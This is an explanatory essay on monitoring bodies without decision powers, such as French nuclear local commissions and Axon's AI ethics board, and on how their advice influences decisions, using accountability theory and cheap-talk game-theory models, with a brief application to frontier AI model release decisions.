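# Monitoring bodies without decision powers for high-risk technologies, and their influence on decisions taken by others

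## What a monitoring body without decision powers is

A monitoring body without decision powers is a standing group that watches over a hazardous technology, brings together people who disagree about it, and reports its findings to the decision-makers. It cannot authorise, forbid or punish. Such bodies exist for nuclear plants, oil terminals and telecoms networks, and have names like commission, council and oversight board.

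One such body, the CLIS de Fessenheim, met in Alsace, in eastern France, on 13 October 2023 to review the safety report for dismantling the Fessenheim nuclear power station, whose two reactors shut down permanently in 2020. The report ran to more than 900 pages, plus some 800 pages of annexes, and EDF, the state-owned utility that runs the site, sent staff to explain it. The minutes, CLIS de Fessenheim's *Compte-rendu de la CLIS du 13 octobre 2023* (2024), describe the worst accident EDF had considered, in which an earthquake brings down the turbine hall while it is full of waste packages, and everything inside burns. EDF put the dose 500 metres away at just under 1 millisievert, a tenth of the level that calls for measures to protect residents. A member from an environmental association asked which pool held the most radioactive parts. Another asked whether EDF ranked hazards from inside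 the plant above those from outside, which it did not. An official of ASN, the nuclear safety authority, gave her own account of the file.

The Fessenheim commission had no power to approve or reject EDF's application to dismantle the nuclear plant. In April 2024 its members adopted a favourable opinion and asked EDF for regular information and for talks about keeping an old railway line, according to CLIS de Fessenheim's *Rapport d'activité 2024*. The safety authority, by then renamed ASNR, gave the government its own opinion in January 2026. The decree appeared in the Journal officiel de la République française (2026) on 3 May. Work in the nuclear buildings still had to wait until ASNR approved new operating rules, according to EDF's *L'Essentiel* (2026). ASNR approved them on 19 June in its *Décision n° CODEP-DRC-2026-033752* (2026).

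### Four features, and where the type ends

A monitoring body without decision powers is a body with mixed membership that monitors over time and issues findings, while someone else makes the decisions. The Fessenheim commission meets all parts of this definition. It dates from 1977, the year the first reactor started up, and plans to continue until the site ceases to count as a nuclear installation. Elected officials, environmental associations, unions, experts and foreign neighbours hold seats, and the operator and regulator attend without a vote.

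The lack of power is partly a choice. ANCLI, the national association of the French local commissions, wants to keep monitoring separate from control, which it leaves to operators and public authorities. *Local Liaison Committees and National Association of Local Liaison Committees* (Baudé, Gadbois and colleagues, 2009) explains that the commissions need to keep their critical distance. A commission that helped run a plant's safety would be monitoring its own work.

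Unlike a monitoring body without decision powers, a regulator can give orders. ASN's inspectors have an enforceable right to enter a nuclear site, whereas observers from a local commission may join an inspection only if the operator agrees, according to ASN's report on 2017. But regulators also advise. According to the slides *Les prochaines étapes du dossier de démantèlement* (2025), ASNR wrote a first draft of the Fessenheim decree for the ministry, which turned it into a draft decree. ASNR then had two months to give an opinion on it. For that decree, ASNR was an adviser like the commission, though a far more influential one. It is still a regulator because the operating rules need its approval. Whether a body has decision powers therefore depends on the decision in question.

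A board committee that can veto a decision, such as a product launch, takes part in that decision however independent its members are. Compulsory opinions are harder to classify. If officials must wait for a body's opinion before deciding, its members can delay the decision by withholding the opinion, which gives them something close to a veto. At Fessenheim, the commission had to deliver its opinion within fifteen days of the end of the public inquiry, which guarded against such delays.

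A hired auditor works for a client, who sets the questions and can take the next contract elsewhere. A monitoring body may also be paid by the company it watches, so funding alone does not separate the two. The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council, which monitors an oil terminal and its tankers in Alaska, is funded annually by Alyeska, the company that operates the terminal. According to the council's own *About the Council*, the contract guarantees its independence and lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. If that holds in practice, Alyeska is not a client in the ordinary sense, because it can neither steer the council's work nor end it.

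A monitoring body keeps working over time, unlike a citizens' jury, which hears evidence for a few days, gives its verdict and disbands. The Nord-Cotentin group in Normandy counts as a monitoring body because it went on working for years, although French ministers set it up in 1997 to answer a single question, about leukaemia near the La Hague nuclear reprocessing plant.

Scientific panels choose members for their competence alone. A mixed body that does science is harder to classify. At Valduc, north of Dijon, the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and a local body called SEIVA monitors the site's effects. A physics professor became its president. In 2000 SEIVA commissioned a study of lichens, which preserve a record of old pollution because they live long and accumulate tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. When the lichen specialist wanted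 to continue the research, SEIVA's environment committee declined to take part. Baudé and colleagues report that the committee considered long-term research unrelated to its task of scrutiny. SEIVA used science to answer questions about one site, and stopped when the research no longer served that purpose.

### Five routes to a decision

A monitoring body without decision powers can still influence others' decisions in five ways. It can put a question on the agenda, change the criteria or data used in an evaluation, supply a finding that the decision-maker cannot ignore, make something public, or lead the decision-maker to adjust in advance because someone will be watching.

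The local commission in the Gard, in southern France, got its question about cancer near the Marcoule nuclear site onto the agenda by letting the question broaden. In the mid-1990s, at the request of people living near the site, it had a hospital team survey cancers in children under fifteen. The team found no raised incidence of malignant blood disorders or thyroid cancer. Because such a survey captures only one moment, the commission then called for a permanent register of every new tumour in the area, citing a register that the environment minister had allowed in Nord-Cotentin. It could not pay for one itself. The departmental council, health insurers, associations and industry joined as partners, partly because the register would also help to study pesticides and chemicals, and the register began work in 2001.

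Fessenheim is an example of a changed evaluation. French reactors undergo a safety review every ten years, and for the 1999–2000 review the commission hired GSIEN, an association of independent scientists, to make its own assessment. GSIEN listed points it considered unresolved, including how the reactor vessel would withstand irradiation beyond thirty years. The safety authority then asked the operator, EDF, for explanations and further checks on those points. This account comes from the commission's own slides, CLIS de Fessenheim's *Mise en œuvre de la visite décennale 3 de la centrale nucléaire*, which don't show whether the authority already had the same doubts.

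A finding can be hard to ignore because the evidence is strong, or because a procedure obliges officials to take note of it. Fessenheim is an example of the second. ASN's *Dossier de démantèlement* (2024) lists the local commission's opinion among the inputs to the regulator's review, along with analyses by the technical institute and a standing group of experts. According to CLIS de Fessenheim's *Conclusions enquête publique demande d'autorisation de démantèlement de l'INB 75* (2024), the commissioners who ran the public inquiry cited the favourable opinion among their grounds. ASNR (2026) also left a line for the commission's observations, with the date blank, in a draft decision amending the rules on the plant's water use and discharges. These procedures ensure that the commission's opinion is mentioned, but they are weak evidence of influence, because the commission agreed with the plan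 and we don't know how a hostile opinion would have been treated.

Publicity did more at Valduc. SEIVA had asked the CEA for the history of its tritium waste and had not received it. In 2005 the lichen specialist, by now working independently of SEIVA, published results that contradicted the CEA's view of the impact, and local and national media took them up. SEIVA asked again. This time the CEA handed over figures for 1963 to 2004, which confirmed a release of around 100 grams of tritium in 1975 against about 1 gram a year more recently. The press coverage moved the decision to disclose. It cannot have caused the fall in emissions, which came earlier. (The Gard and Valduc stories both come from case studies that the local bodies wrote about themselves, and failures are probably scarcer in them than in life.)

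Anticipation is the hardest route of influence to see, because the minutes of a meeting don't record how someone improved a plan beforehand. Mark Bovens argues in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that many officials foresee a negative judgement and adjust their policies to avoid it. He gives the example of inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain who put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, but head teachers felt increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public.

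### Accountability with borrowed consequences

Bovens's wider theory helps to explain why a body without sanctions might matter at all. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify what he did, and a forum, which can question him and pass judgement; the actor may then face consequences. It runs through three stages:

- information: the actor tells the forum about his conduct;
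- debate: the forum asks questions and tests the answers;
- judgement: the forum approves or condemns, and consequences may follow.

Publishing documents does not meet this definition, since nobody in particular has to examine them.

A monitoring body usually has the first stage, information, in part. French local commissions receive information from the operator, the regulator and other state services, while SEIVA, which monitors a military site, spent years obtaining it. These bodies are strongest in debate. Before the Fessenheim commission gave its opinion, a smaller working group studied the decommissioning file and sent questions on radiological risk, the final state of the site and the effects on the area to EDF, the regulator and the technical institute. All three answered at short notice, according to CLIS de Fessenheim's *Proposition d'avis de la CLIS à la demande d'autorisation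 de démantèlement* (2024). A monitoring body can also pass judgement, in the sense that it can publish an opinion.

A monitoring body without decision powers cannot impose consequences itself. Bovens holds that without the possibility of some sanction, there is only a non-committal exchange of information. But he writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone yet often obtain redress. Many audit offices are in a similar position. They expose waste and suggest improvements, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability, in which the overseer has little power over the body it oversees but reports to someone who has a lot. He is more doubtful about panels of interest groups to which an agency answers voluntarily, since judgement and sanction are often missing there.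 A monitoring body can resemble an audit office or one of these panels, depending on who reads its reports and what that reader can do.

The scheme is hard to apply neatly to a body like Fessenheim's. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, and he treats giving an opinion on a plan separately, as consultation. The Fessenheim commission does both. It gave its view on the dismantling plan, and it questions EDF about the past year's discharges. The two tasks probably strengthen each other, since an official who dismisses the commission's warning, unlike one who dismisses a citizens' jury, knows that the same people will be there when the results come in.

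The other complication is that the party giving account is mostly the operator, while someone else makes the decision. Under the procedure that ASN described to the commission, members can give their views in three ways: a formal opinion for the public inquiry, a hearing on the draft decree, and a letter or online comment on the regulator's later decisions. ASNR's *Avis n° 2026-AV-020* (2026) confirms that the authority offered both the commission and EDF a hearing before it advised the government, and that EDF declined. None of these steps requires officials to report what they did with the commission's views, so the commission can hold the operator to account much more easily than the decision-maker.

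### Frontier models and release decisions

The same separation between watching and deciding could apply to artificial intelligence. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such a model may write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. The company that trains it then faces a release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, when, to whom, and with what safeguards. It may keep the model for its own staff, admit a few selected customers, or sell access to the public while running the model on machines it controls. It may also publish the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that allow anyone with enough computing power to run the model. Once others have copied the weights, the company can no longer restrict or withdraw the model as it could if it had only hosted it. The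 main safety question is what a given group of users could do with the model, or what the model might do when it acts on its own, and the company that wants to sell the model holds much of the evidence.

The nearest precedent in a digital industry is a British telecoms oversight board. From 2014 it reviewed the work of a centre that examined the security of network equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The board's members included Huawei executives.

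| Body | Technology | Members | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fessenheim commission, France | Nuclear power station, now in dismantling | Elected officials, associations, unions, experts, German and Swiss neighbours | The government by decree; the nuclear regulator on operating rules |
| Nord-Cotentin group, France | Nuclear reprocessing plant and neighbouring nuclear sites | Experts from operators, public institutes and critical associations | Ministers and the nuclear regulator |
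| Prince William Sound council, United States | Oil terminal and tankers | Local communities, Alaska Native groups, fishing, aquaculture, tourism, recreation and environmental groups | The oil industry and the public agencies that regulate it |
| Huawei oversight board, United Kingdom | Telecoms network equipment | Government officials, network operators, Huawei executives | The government and the network operators |

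## Deciding whether a body without powers is enough

Anyone who sets up a monitoring body has to decide what happens when its members object. If the members can only advise, as is nearly the case for the Fessenheim commission, the decision-maker can read the objection and carry on. If the decision-maker has a duty to respond, they still make the choice but must publicly accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons, by a deadline. If the members have a veto, they can stop the decision.

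The options differ in how easily officials can ignore the members. An official can ignore plain advice without consequence unless someone notices. An official with a duty to respond has to give a reason under his own name, which journalists, courts and opponents can then challenge. An official facing a veto has to persuade the members or get the rule changed. More power is not always better for safety, because a veto has drawbacks of its own and plain advice works well under some conditions, which economists have described fairly exactly.

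### How much a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker needs to know. The adviser can say anything without penalty but cannot prove it, and the decision-maker does not promise to follow her advice. The two want somewhat different outcomes, and both know the size of the difference (b in the model).

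Suppose a nuclear plant has shut down for repairs that may take anything from 0 to 100 days, with every length equally likely. The adviser knows how long the repairs will take. The regulator wants the shutdown to last exactly that long, while the adviser, who is more cautious, always wants five more days. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual length of the shutdown and the length they want. If 100 days is scaled to 1, the five-day gap between their preferences, b, is 0.05.

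The adviser cannot credibly give an exact number of days. If the regulator believed exact figures, the adviser would say 35 whenever the repairs needed 30, to get the shutdown she wants. The regulator would learn to subtract five, the adviser would add another five, and her figures would soon be useless. Rough statements are more credible, because exaggerating from "short" to "medium" would get her a longer shutdown than she wants.

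With a gap of five days, the adviser can make at most three distinct statements: the repairs need less than about 13 days, between 13 and 47, or more than 47. The regulator then orders the middle of the stated range, which is about 7, 30 or 73 days. With three statements, these are the only cut points that give her no reason to lie. If the repairs need 13.3 days, she wants an order of 18.3 days, halfway between the short and medium orders, so she likes them equally. She prefers the short order if the repairs need slightly less time than that, and the medium one if they need slightly more.

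An adviser can credibly send N different messages only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. The range covered by the first message has length (1 − 2bN(N−1))/N, and each later range is 4b longer than the one before, according to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this case as a benchmark for the honesty of language models. Because the ranges widen in the direction of the adviser's bias, a cautious adviser can be fairly precise about small problems, but her most alarming message covers more than half the scale.

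| Gap b | Messages | Cut points | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact report | None needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing conveyed | None | 0.083 |

The last column gives the decision-maker's average squared error, which is 0.083 if he hears nothing. When the disagreement is small, the advice keeps most of its value. As the disagreement grows, the advice first becomes less precise, and it loses most of its value well before the adviser stops advising. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) finds that, in this case, the disagreement must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four.

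These figures are the best that the two can achieve. Another stable outcome always exists, in which the regulator expects empty talk and ignores it, so the adviser has no reason to choose her words with care. An advisory body can get stuck there even if its members and the officials agree on nearly everything. Both sides lose by this, since Sobel and Crawford showed that, before the adviser learns the facts, she and the regulator would both prefer the outcome with the most messages. Exaggerating doesn't gain the adviser longer shutdowns on average either, because the regulator corrects for it.

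The same arithmetic is also an argument for giving the adviser power. If the regulator let her set the length of every shutdown, each would run five days too long, and his average squared error would be 0.0025 instead of 0.016. Even with a gap of 0.2, his error would be 0.04 if he handed over the decision, against 0.061 if he only listened. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reports a related result by other economists, that a decision-maker does better by binding himself to an arbitrator's ruling than by hearing the adviser through a neutral go-between. But these results assume that the adviser knows the truth exactly. They also concern someone who sets the outcome, whereas the holder of a veto can only block it.

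### Publicity, repetition and evidence

The adviser in the basic model speaks once, in private, and can prove nothing. A monitoring body meets year after year, usually publishes, and can often point to measurements. Each of these differences should help the monitoring body.

An adviser and a decision-maker who deal with each other repeatedly can strike a bargain. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), which treats the same standard case, the adviser reports truthfully and the decision-maker in return moves towards the adviser's preference, though never more than halfway. If repairs need 30 days, the shutdown would last between 30 and 32.5 days. The bargain depends on both sides caring about future meetings, which is a good reason to prefer a standing body to a panel that disbands.

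Advice that would not be believable in private can be believable when it is given publicly. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extended the model to two listeners and found cases in which an adviser can inform neither privately but can inform both with a public statement. For example, an expert who wants the regulator to be stricter and the residents to be calmer would, in private, exaggerate the danger to the regulator and play it down to the residents. She cannot do both in one published report, so each audience has more reason to trust it.

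Evidence that others can check helps most. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Crawford–Sobel approach with an earlier one, from 1981, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. In that approach, if a cautious adviser withholds an inspection report, the regulator will guess that the damage is slight, so the adviser has every reason to show it. This works only if the adviser has the report and the regulator knows it. SEIVA waited years for the figures on Valduc's tritium waste, and no voting rule would have made up for not having them.

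(Several advisers with opposed interests can also correct one another, which is one argument for mixed membership.)

All these versions share the assumption that the decision-maker wants to know the truth and will act on it, which a campaigner might find naive.

### Tokenism, co-optation and the replies

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, gave the best-known objection to advisory bodies in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation up to citizen control. She classed three middle rungs (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism. Placation, where citizens have seats and may give advice but the powerful keep the right to decide, closely matches a monitoring body without decision powers. She objected that such arrangements let officials claim to have considered every side while they go on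 as before.

The American sociologist Philip Selznick described another danger, co-optation, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He used the term for an organisation absorbing outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to itself. His case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South and emphasised working through local institutions. Co-opted outsiders sometimes get visible seats and a share of the responsibility without any real power. Those strong enough to get real power, as established farming interests did at the TVA, bend the organisation's policy towards their own ends. Likewise, a monitoring body's critics may soften after years of courteous meetings, or its best-organised members may use it to pursue their own business.

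Defenders of advisory bodies have three replies, each with a weak point. The most practical is that a company or minister can create an advisory body in weeks, while a body with a legal veto needs a law. But a company can close an advisory body just as quickly.

The reply about responsibility is stronger. If members approve a decision that turns out badly, they share the blame, and the company can say that independent people agreed to it. If they only advise, the decision-maker remains answerable, and members can question that person afterwards without defending their own vote. A company can still use their names as cover, but a published objection makes that much harder.

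The remaining argument for a body without powers is that it can include some critics who would refuse to authorise a technology they oppose but are willing to ask questions about it. However, their presence can make the body look more independent than it is.

Whether a body is a token depends largely on whether its advice ever changes the decision-maker's plans. A body hosted by the company that makes the decisions is a hard test, because the company picks the members and can remove them.

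### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts from computer science, law, policing and civil liberties. Axon promised two meetings a year and one or two public reports. Board member Jeremy Gillula worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, but served in a personal capacity. He described the board's role as advisory in MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. The advisory role probably made it easier for someone with his job to serve alongside police chiefs.

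For about four years the arrangement seemed to work. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice and kept facial recognition off its body cameras. It later withdrew a tool for collecting social media content, and the members also credited this to their work, in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon accepted nearly all the board's recommendations on a licence-plate reader, according to Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. These accounts come from the advisers' side, because the board's chair, Barry Friedman, founded the Policing Project, a centre at New York University. The facial recognition decision also had other causes. Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* mentions studies that found the software unreliable and biased, and a public backlash that pushed Axon and the large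 technology companies to pause sales to police.

The harder test began in 2021, when Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone. The members spent more than a year on it and narrowed the question to a pilot in which officers would use the drone only where approaching an armed person would endanger them and they might otherwise fire a gun. They then drew up safeguards, such as a lock that would prevent firing until a supervisor confirmed that the use was lawful. In May 2022 they voted eight to four against the pilot, even with all the safeguards.

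*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives both sides' reasons. The majority doubted that police forces would follow the rules, because enforcement is weak and the some 18,000 agencies differ greatly. The minority pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought a weapon that works at a distance might reduce that number. The research could not settle the disagreement. A review that Axon funded at the board's request found only three studies that could show whether Tasers change how often police use force, and their results were mixed.

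Less than three weeks after the vote, and nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it had formally begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company now spoke of putting drones in schools, a use the board had never evaluated. Axon had told the members shortly before the announcement, and they had objected. Friedman said he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without the consultation that the board's operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). On 6 June 2022, nine of the twelve members resigned. Axon paused the project the same day, and Smith said the reaction had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues, according to the Associated Press's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022).

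The resignations and the public outcry influenced Axon when the board's vote had not. But members can resign only once, and the effect faded. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council under one of its own executive vice presidents. A year later The Markup could find no public reports from the council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. By then Axon had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, and was still exploring the Taser drone, though it had no product for sale. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 faces on watch lists. Smith called the test early-stage research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish the evaluations behind that claim.

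Smith gives a more favourable account of the new council. In Police1's *Axon CEO Rick Smith urges police leaders to help shape the future* (2026), he said that its recommendations had not always been easy to hear and that Axon preferred to learn of concerns early. His account may be true. Early, private advice is the most likely to improve a product before it is announced, but outsiders have to take the company's word about it.

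Arnstein's charge of tokenism therefore fits the end of the board's existence better than the beginning. Axon gave way on several products while the board lasted, but not on an idea that its chief executive had promoted in a 2019 book and that seemed urgent after a massacre. Co-optation does not describe the members well, since most of them left when the company broke its word.

A duty to respond might have slowed Axon down by requiring it to publish its reasons for rejecting the vote. But Axon had already broken a promise to consult the board. A veto in the company's own rules would have had the same weakness, because the managers who grant such a power can usually suspend it. A reliable veto would need to rest on a law or on a contract that someone outside the company can enforce. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was among those who resigned, similarly told The Markup that law had to be the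 backstop.

A veto over one company cannot bind its competitors either. Another firm, Mithril Defense, is supplying schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia with drones that carry pepper spray, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*. A binding veto at Axon would also have ended a pilot that a third of the board thought could save lives. The pilot never ran, so nobody knows which side was right.

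Google's attempt was much shorter. It announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council for AI on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it on 4 April, before the members gave any advice. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google had chosen the members itself, without securing the consent of the people whose trust the council needed. The case provides little evidence about whether advice works, but it shows how easily a company can end a body it created by announcement.

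### When advice alone is a poor choice

Advice is weakest where a mistake is irreversible. Axon could pause its Taser drone because it had not yet sold any. Once a company has published the weights of an AI model, neither criticism nor resignations will help much. Someone needs the power to block such decisions beforehand. A regulator could hold that power, with the monitoring body advising it. A modest alternative is a compulsory opinion with a short deadline, like the one at Fessenheim. If the company could not waive the rule, this would at least prevent another announcement like Axon's.

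Advice is also a poor choice if the decision-maker doesn't mind bad publicity. The CEA released its tritium figures after the press had taken up the subject, and Axon paused after its board walked out. A firm with few competitors and no public customers might not have responded to such pressure. Advice is a poor choice, too, if secrecy protects the decision-maker. Axon's board members had signed agreements not to disclose unannounced products, and their report on the drone used only what the company had already made public. Axon had agreed to a public report on the vote, but if it had broken that agreement and developed the drone without announcing it, the members could have said much less.

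A very wide gap in aims is harder to remedy. In the model, the decision-maker stops listening to an adviser whose preferences are too far from his own. Decision-makers similarly stop listening to a body whose members all want the technology banned. A veto would make the members' objections binding, but they would object every time, which would effectively ban the technology. A government that wants a ban should pass one openly. Otherwise, it needs a regulator with published criteria and members whose views differ enough for their agreement to be informative.

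Advice that the decision-maker has a duty to respond to is probably enough when decisions recur, can be corrected, and are made by someone who cares about his reputation. It keeps responsibility in one place and requires little more of the decision-maker than an explanation. Where nothing stronger is available, advice without this duty can be a start, as long as the body's members have their own access to evidence and the right to publish.

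## Choosing the members and paying for the body

A regulator who hears from a single biased adviser learns only roughly what the adviser knows, because nobody else is there to offer a correction. A body with mixed membership adds people who would like to correct the adviser, but whether the regulator learns more depends on what those people want, what they know and who pays them.

### What an opposed adviser adds

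In the nuclear shutdown example, repairs may need anything from 0 to 100 days. This time an inspection report shows that they need 30. The operator, who wants a short shutdown, and a residents' association, which wants a long one, both have copies. Each can withhold the report but cannot forge it. If the regulator is about to order 20 days, the association will show him the report, and if he is about to order 40, the operator will. An order of 30 days is the only one that gives neither party a reason to show it.

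Paul Milgrom and John Roberts set out this argument in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). When rival parties supply the evidence, the regulator can simply believe what they show him, without having to interpret silence as he would with a single party. The conditions are demanding. The evidence must be checkable, the parties must have it, and whatever mistake the regulator is about to make, at least one party must prefer the decision he would make if he knew all the facts.

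Much advice consists of judgements that nobody can check. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan model this case with two advisers who know the truth, the second of whom speaks after hearing the first. The regulator learns no more from both than from the less biased one alone if they are biased in the same direction, but learns more by hearing both if their biases are opposed and neither is extreme.

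For example, suppose the cautious adviser again wants five days more than the repairs need, and an engineer from the operator wants five days fewer. The engineer would always object, so the regulator can't believe every objection. But it can accept an objection that would hurt the engineer if the cautious adviser had told the truth.

Suppose the repairs need 30 days and she claims 35. If 35 were true, the engineer would want 30 and would prefer 35 to anything under 25. So if he asks for 24, the regulator can infer that her claim is false, and orders 24. The engineer is content because he wants 25, but she ends up 11 days short of the 35 she wanted. If she says 30 instead, the engineer would have to ask for less than 20 to be believed, and he prefers 30 to that, so she does best by telling the truth.

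This check fails for short repairs. If she claims nine days, a believable objection would have to name a negative number of days, so she can exaggerate safely and her advice about short repairs stays imprecise. Krishna and Morgan proved that two advisers who speak once each never reveal everything, but that a chance to rebut can lead them to do so. A mixed body therefore has a reason to return to the same question at a second meeting.

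Both results weaken if the members collude. In the example, no figure is better for both advisers than the truth, so they would need something else to trade to make collusion worthwhile. The operator might pay for the association's office, or the association might accept a short shutdown in return for cleaner discharges into the river. Some members also share an interest without any deal. A plant manager and a union delegate may disagree about staffing, but both lose if the plant closes.

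The results weaken just as much if one side holds all the data. If only the operator has the inspection report, the association can complain about an order of 20 days but can't show that it should be 30. The regulator again has only one informed adviser, even though the extra seats make the meeting look balanced.

Members of real committees also bargain. The political scientist Eva Krick uses the term "hybrid advisory committee" for a body made up of officials, academics and interest groups. In *Negotiated Expertise in Policy-Making* (2015), which draws on German experience, she treats such a committee's advice as both a summary of what members know and the result of negotiation between them. A government has good reason to want a negotiated text, because the groups that signed it will find it awkward to oppose the policy later. Bargaining is riskier for a monitoring body, because members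 may agree on a wrong figure that is acceptable to all of them.

### Who sits on the French commissions

France has local commissions that bring together opposed interests at almost every civil nuclear site. After the government decided in 1974 to build reactors on a large scale, opponents at Fessenheim failed to stop the plant but got a body to monitor it. In December 1981 the prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, issued a circular calling for a local information commission at every important nuclear site. The circular was not binding, but Baudé and colleagues report that the departmental councils, roughly equivalent to county councils, generally followed it. The transparency law of 13 June 2006 made the commissions compulsory. There are now 35, according to ASNR's *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026).

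The law requires the commissions to monitor safety, radiation protection and the site's effects on people and the environment, and to inform the public and discuss these matters with it. They can commission expert studies and have the site's discharges measured. Their national association, now spelled ANCCLI, has a scientific committee and working groups on subjects such as waste and health, which give small commissions some expertise they could not afford alone.

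A commission's members come from four groups. Elected officials hold at least half the seats. Environmental associations often drive the work, though their delegates are mostly volunteers who sometimes also spend their own money. Unions and business form the third group, and the union delegates usually work at the plant, so they notice changes in staffing or equipment early. The fourth group is people with useful knowledge, such as scientists and lawyers. Suitable candidates are scarce because the work is demanding and most already have demanding jobs. A commission can be large, with about 60 members at Golfech and 120 at Nogent-sur-Seine when Baudé and colleagues wrote, but far fewer are active.

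The president of the departmental council sets up each civil commission and either chairs it or picks another elected official to do so, according to ASN's report on 2018. Neither the operator nor the safety regulator picks the members, which is an advantage over Axon's ethics board. At about fifteen defence sites, the State appoints the members of similar committees.

A commission with these members can be balanced on one question and lopsided on the next, even though their interests are well opposed on paper. Some of the associations openly want to end nuclear power. The elected majority is harder to place, because mayors answer to residents who would suffer from an accident, but the plant brings their area jobs and tax revenue. The officials may join the unions and local business in siding with the operator on a proposal to close a reactor, yet they have good reason to side with the residents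 after a leak into the river. A list of the members' categories therefore won't show on which questions the commission is balanced.

Much of the work falls to a few people. At Cattenom, near the border with Luxembourg, the commission met twice in 2025, according to CLI de Cattenom's *Rapport d'activité pour l'année 2025*. When EDF asked to change the plant's limits on discharges, four local elected officials and Roger Spautz of Greenpeace Luxembourg volunteered to prepare the commission's opinion. They questioned EDF and the regulator by video in November, and the secretary sent the opinion five weeks later. Two members observed inspections. One of them, a union delegate, then gave the commission his own analysis of an inspection on earthquake risk, which no member had done before. The commission planned two training courses for elected officials but cancelled both for lack of participants.

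The same report shows how much depends on the secretariat. EDF declared 48 safety events specific to the plant in 2025 and informed the commission of all of them. But members automatically receive information only about events at level 1 or above on the international severity scale, which covered three of the 48. The other 45 may well have been trivial, but a member looking for a pattern in small faults has to know that they exist and ask about them.

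### Three years in Nord-Cotentin

For *The role of the public in the French nuclear sector*, Kerveillant (2018) followed the commission in Nord-Cotentin, Normandy, for three years. This commission is a different body from the expert group that ministers set up there to study leukaemia. She sat in on meetings and staff training, listened to recordings of general meetings, and read archives, newsletters and emails. She also visited nuclear sites with the members, had lunch with them, and interviewed members, operators and officials.

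The commission could draw on an unusually large number of scientists because so many live in the area. A few highly qualified members, some with a national reputation, explained the technical files to the rest. The lay members, who included site employees and pensioners, learned through years of reading and arguing. Eventually they could work through hundreds of reports together and form an opinion on most of the questions in them. Several members knew the sites from having worked there. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, some members travelled to Japan to investigate. Several months later they published a white paper with questions for EDF and the French state.

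Their inquiries often started with an incident. The operator sent a summary within a few days, the safety authority wrote a briefing, and the operator then presented the case at a meeting, with diagrams and photographs. The members then asked for more information, heard their experts and sometimes discussed the case for months, although they could have simply listened to the presentation.

The members and the operator carried out detailed inquiries together on technical matters within the members' competence, but the inquiry stalled when the members asked about management or the organisation of work. Kerveillant studied three incidents in depth and found that the reporting on each left out a major fact. She attributes the failures to censorship inside the companies, gaps in the members' own skills and methods, and other organisations' refusal to accept the commission as a partner in an inquiry.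 Several of the officials she interviewed thought that the safety authority and its technical institute already had enough expertise. Some inspectors also felt that they would look bad at their job if the commission found something important.

These findings fit the theory about consulting several advisers rather well. The members could test the operator's account where they had knowledge of their own, but their differing interests helped little where only the operator knew what had happened.

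Kerveillant also found that the commission had lost some of its drive. The 2006 law brought statutes, elections and formal rules, and put the departmental councils in charge of administration. Members told her that debate had become harder and that the councils' organisers sometimes seemed uninterested. They also saw a conflict of interest, saying that a council that receives money from the nuclear industry will find it hard to challenge the operators.

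The law may be only partly to blame. Residents had lived beside the sites for about sixty years, many of them depended on the industry for work, and their interest was fading anyway. The study can't separate the two causes because it didn't compare commissions that had become formal bodies with those that hadn't. Formal status also brought benefits, because operators now have to tell the commissions about incidents. The technical institute, whose staff were among the people interviewed, supported the research financially, though the findings are not favourable to it.

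### The merger of 2024

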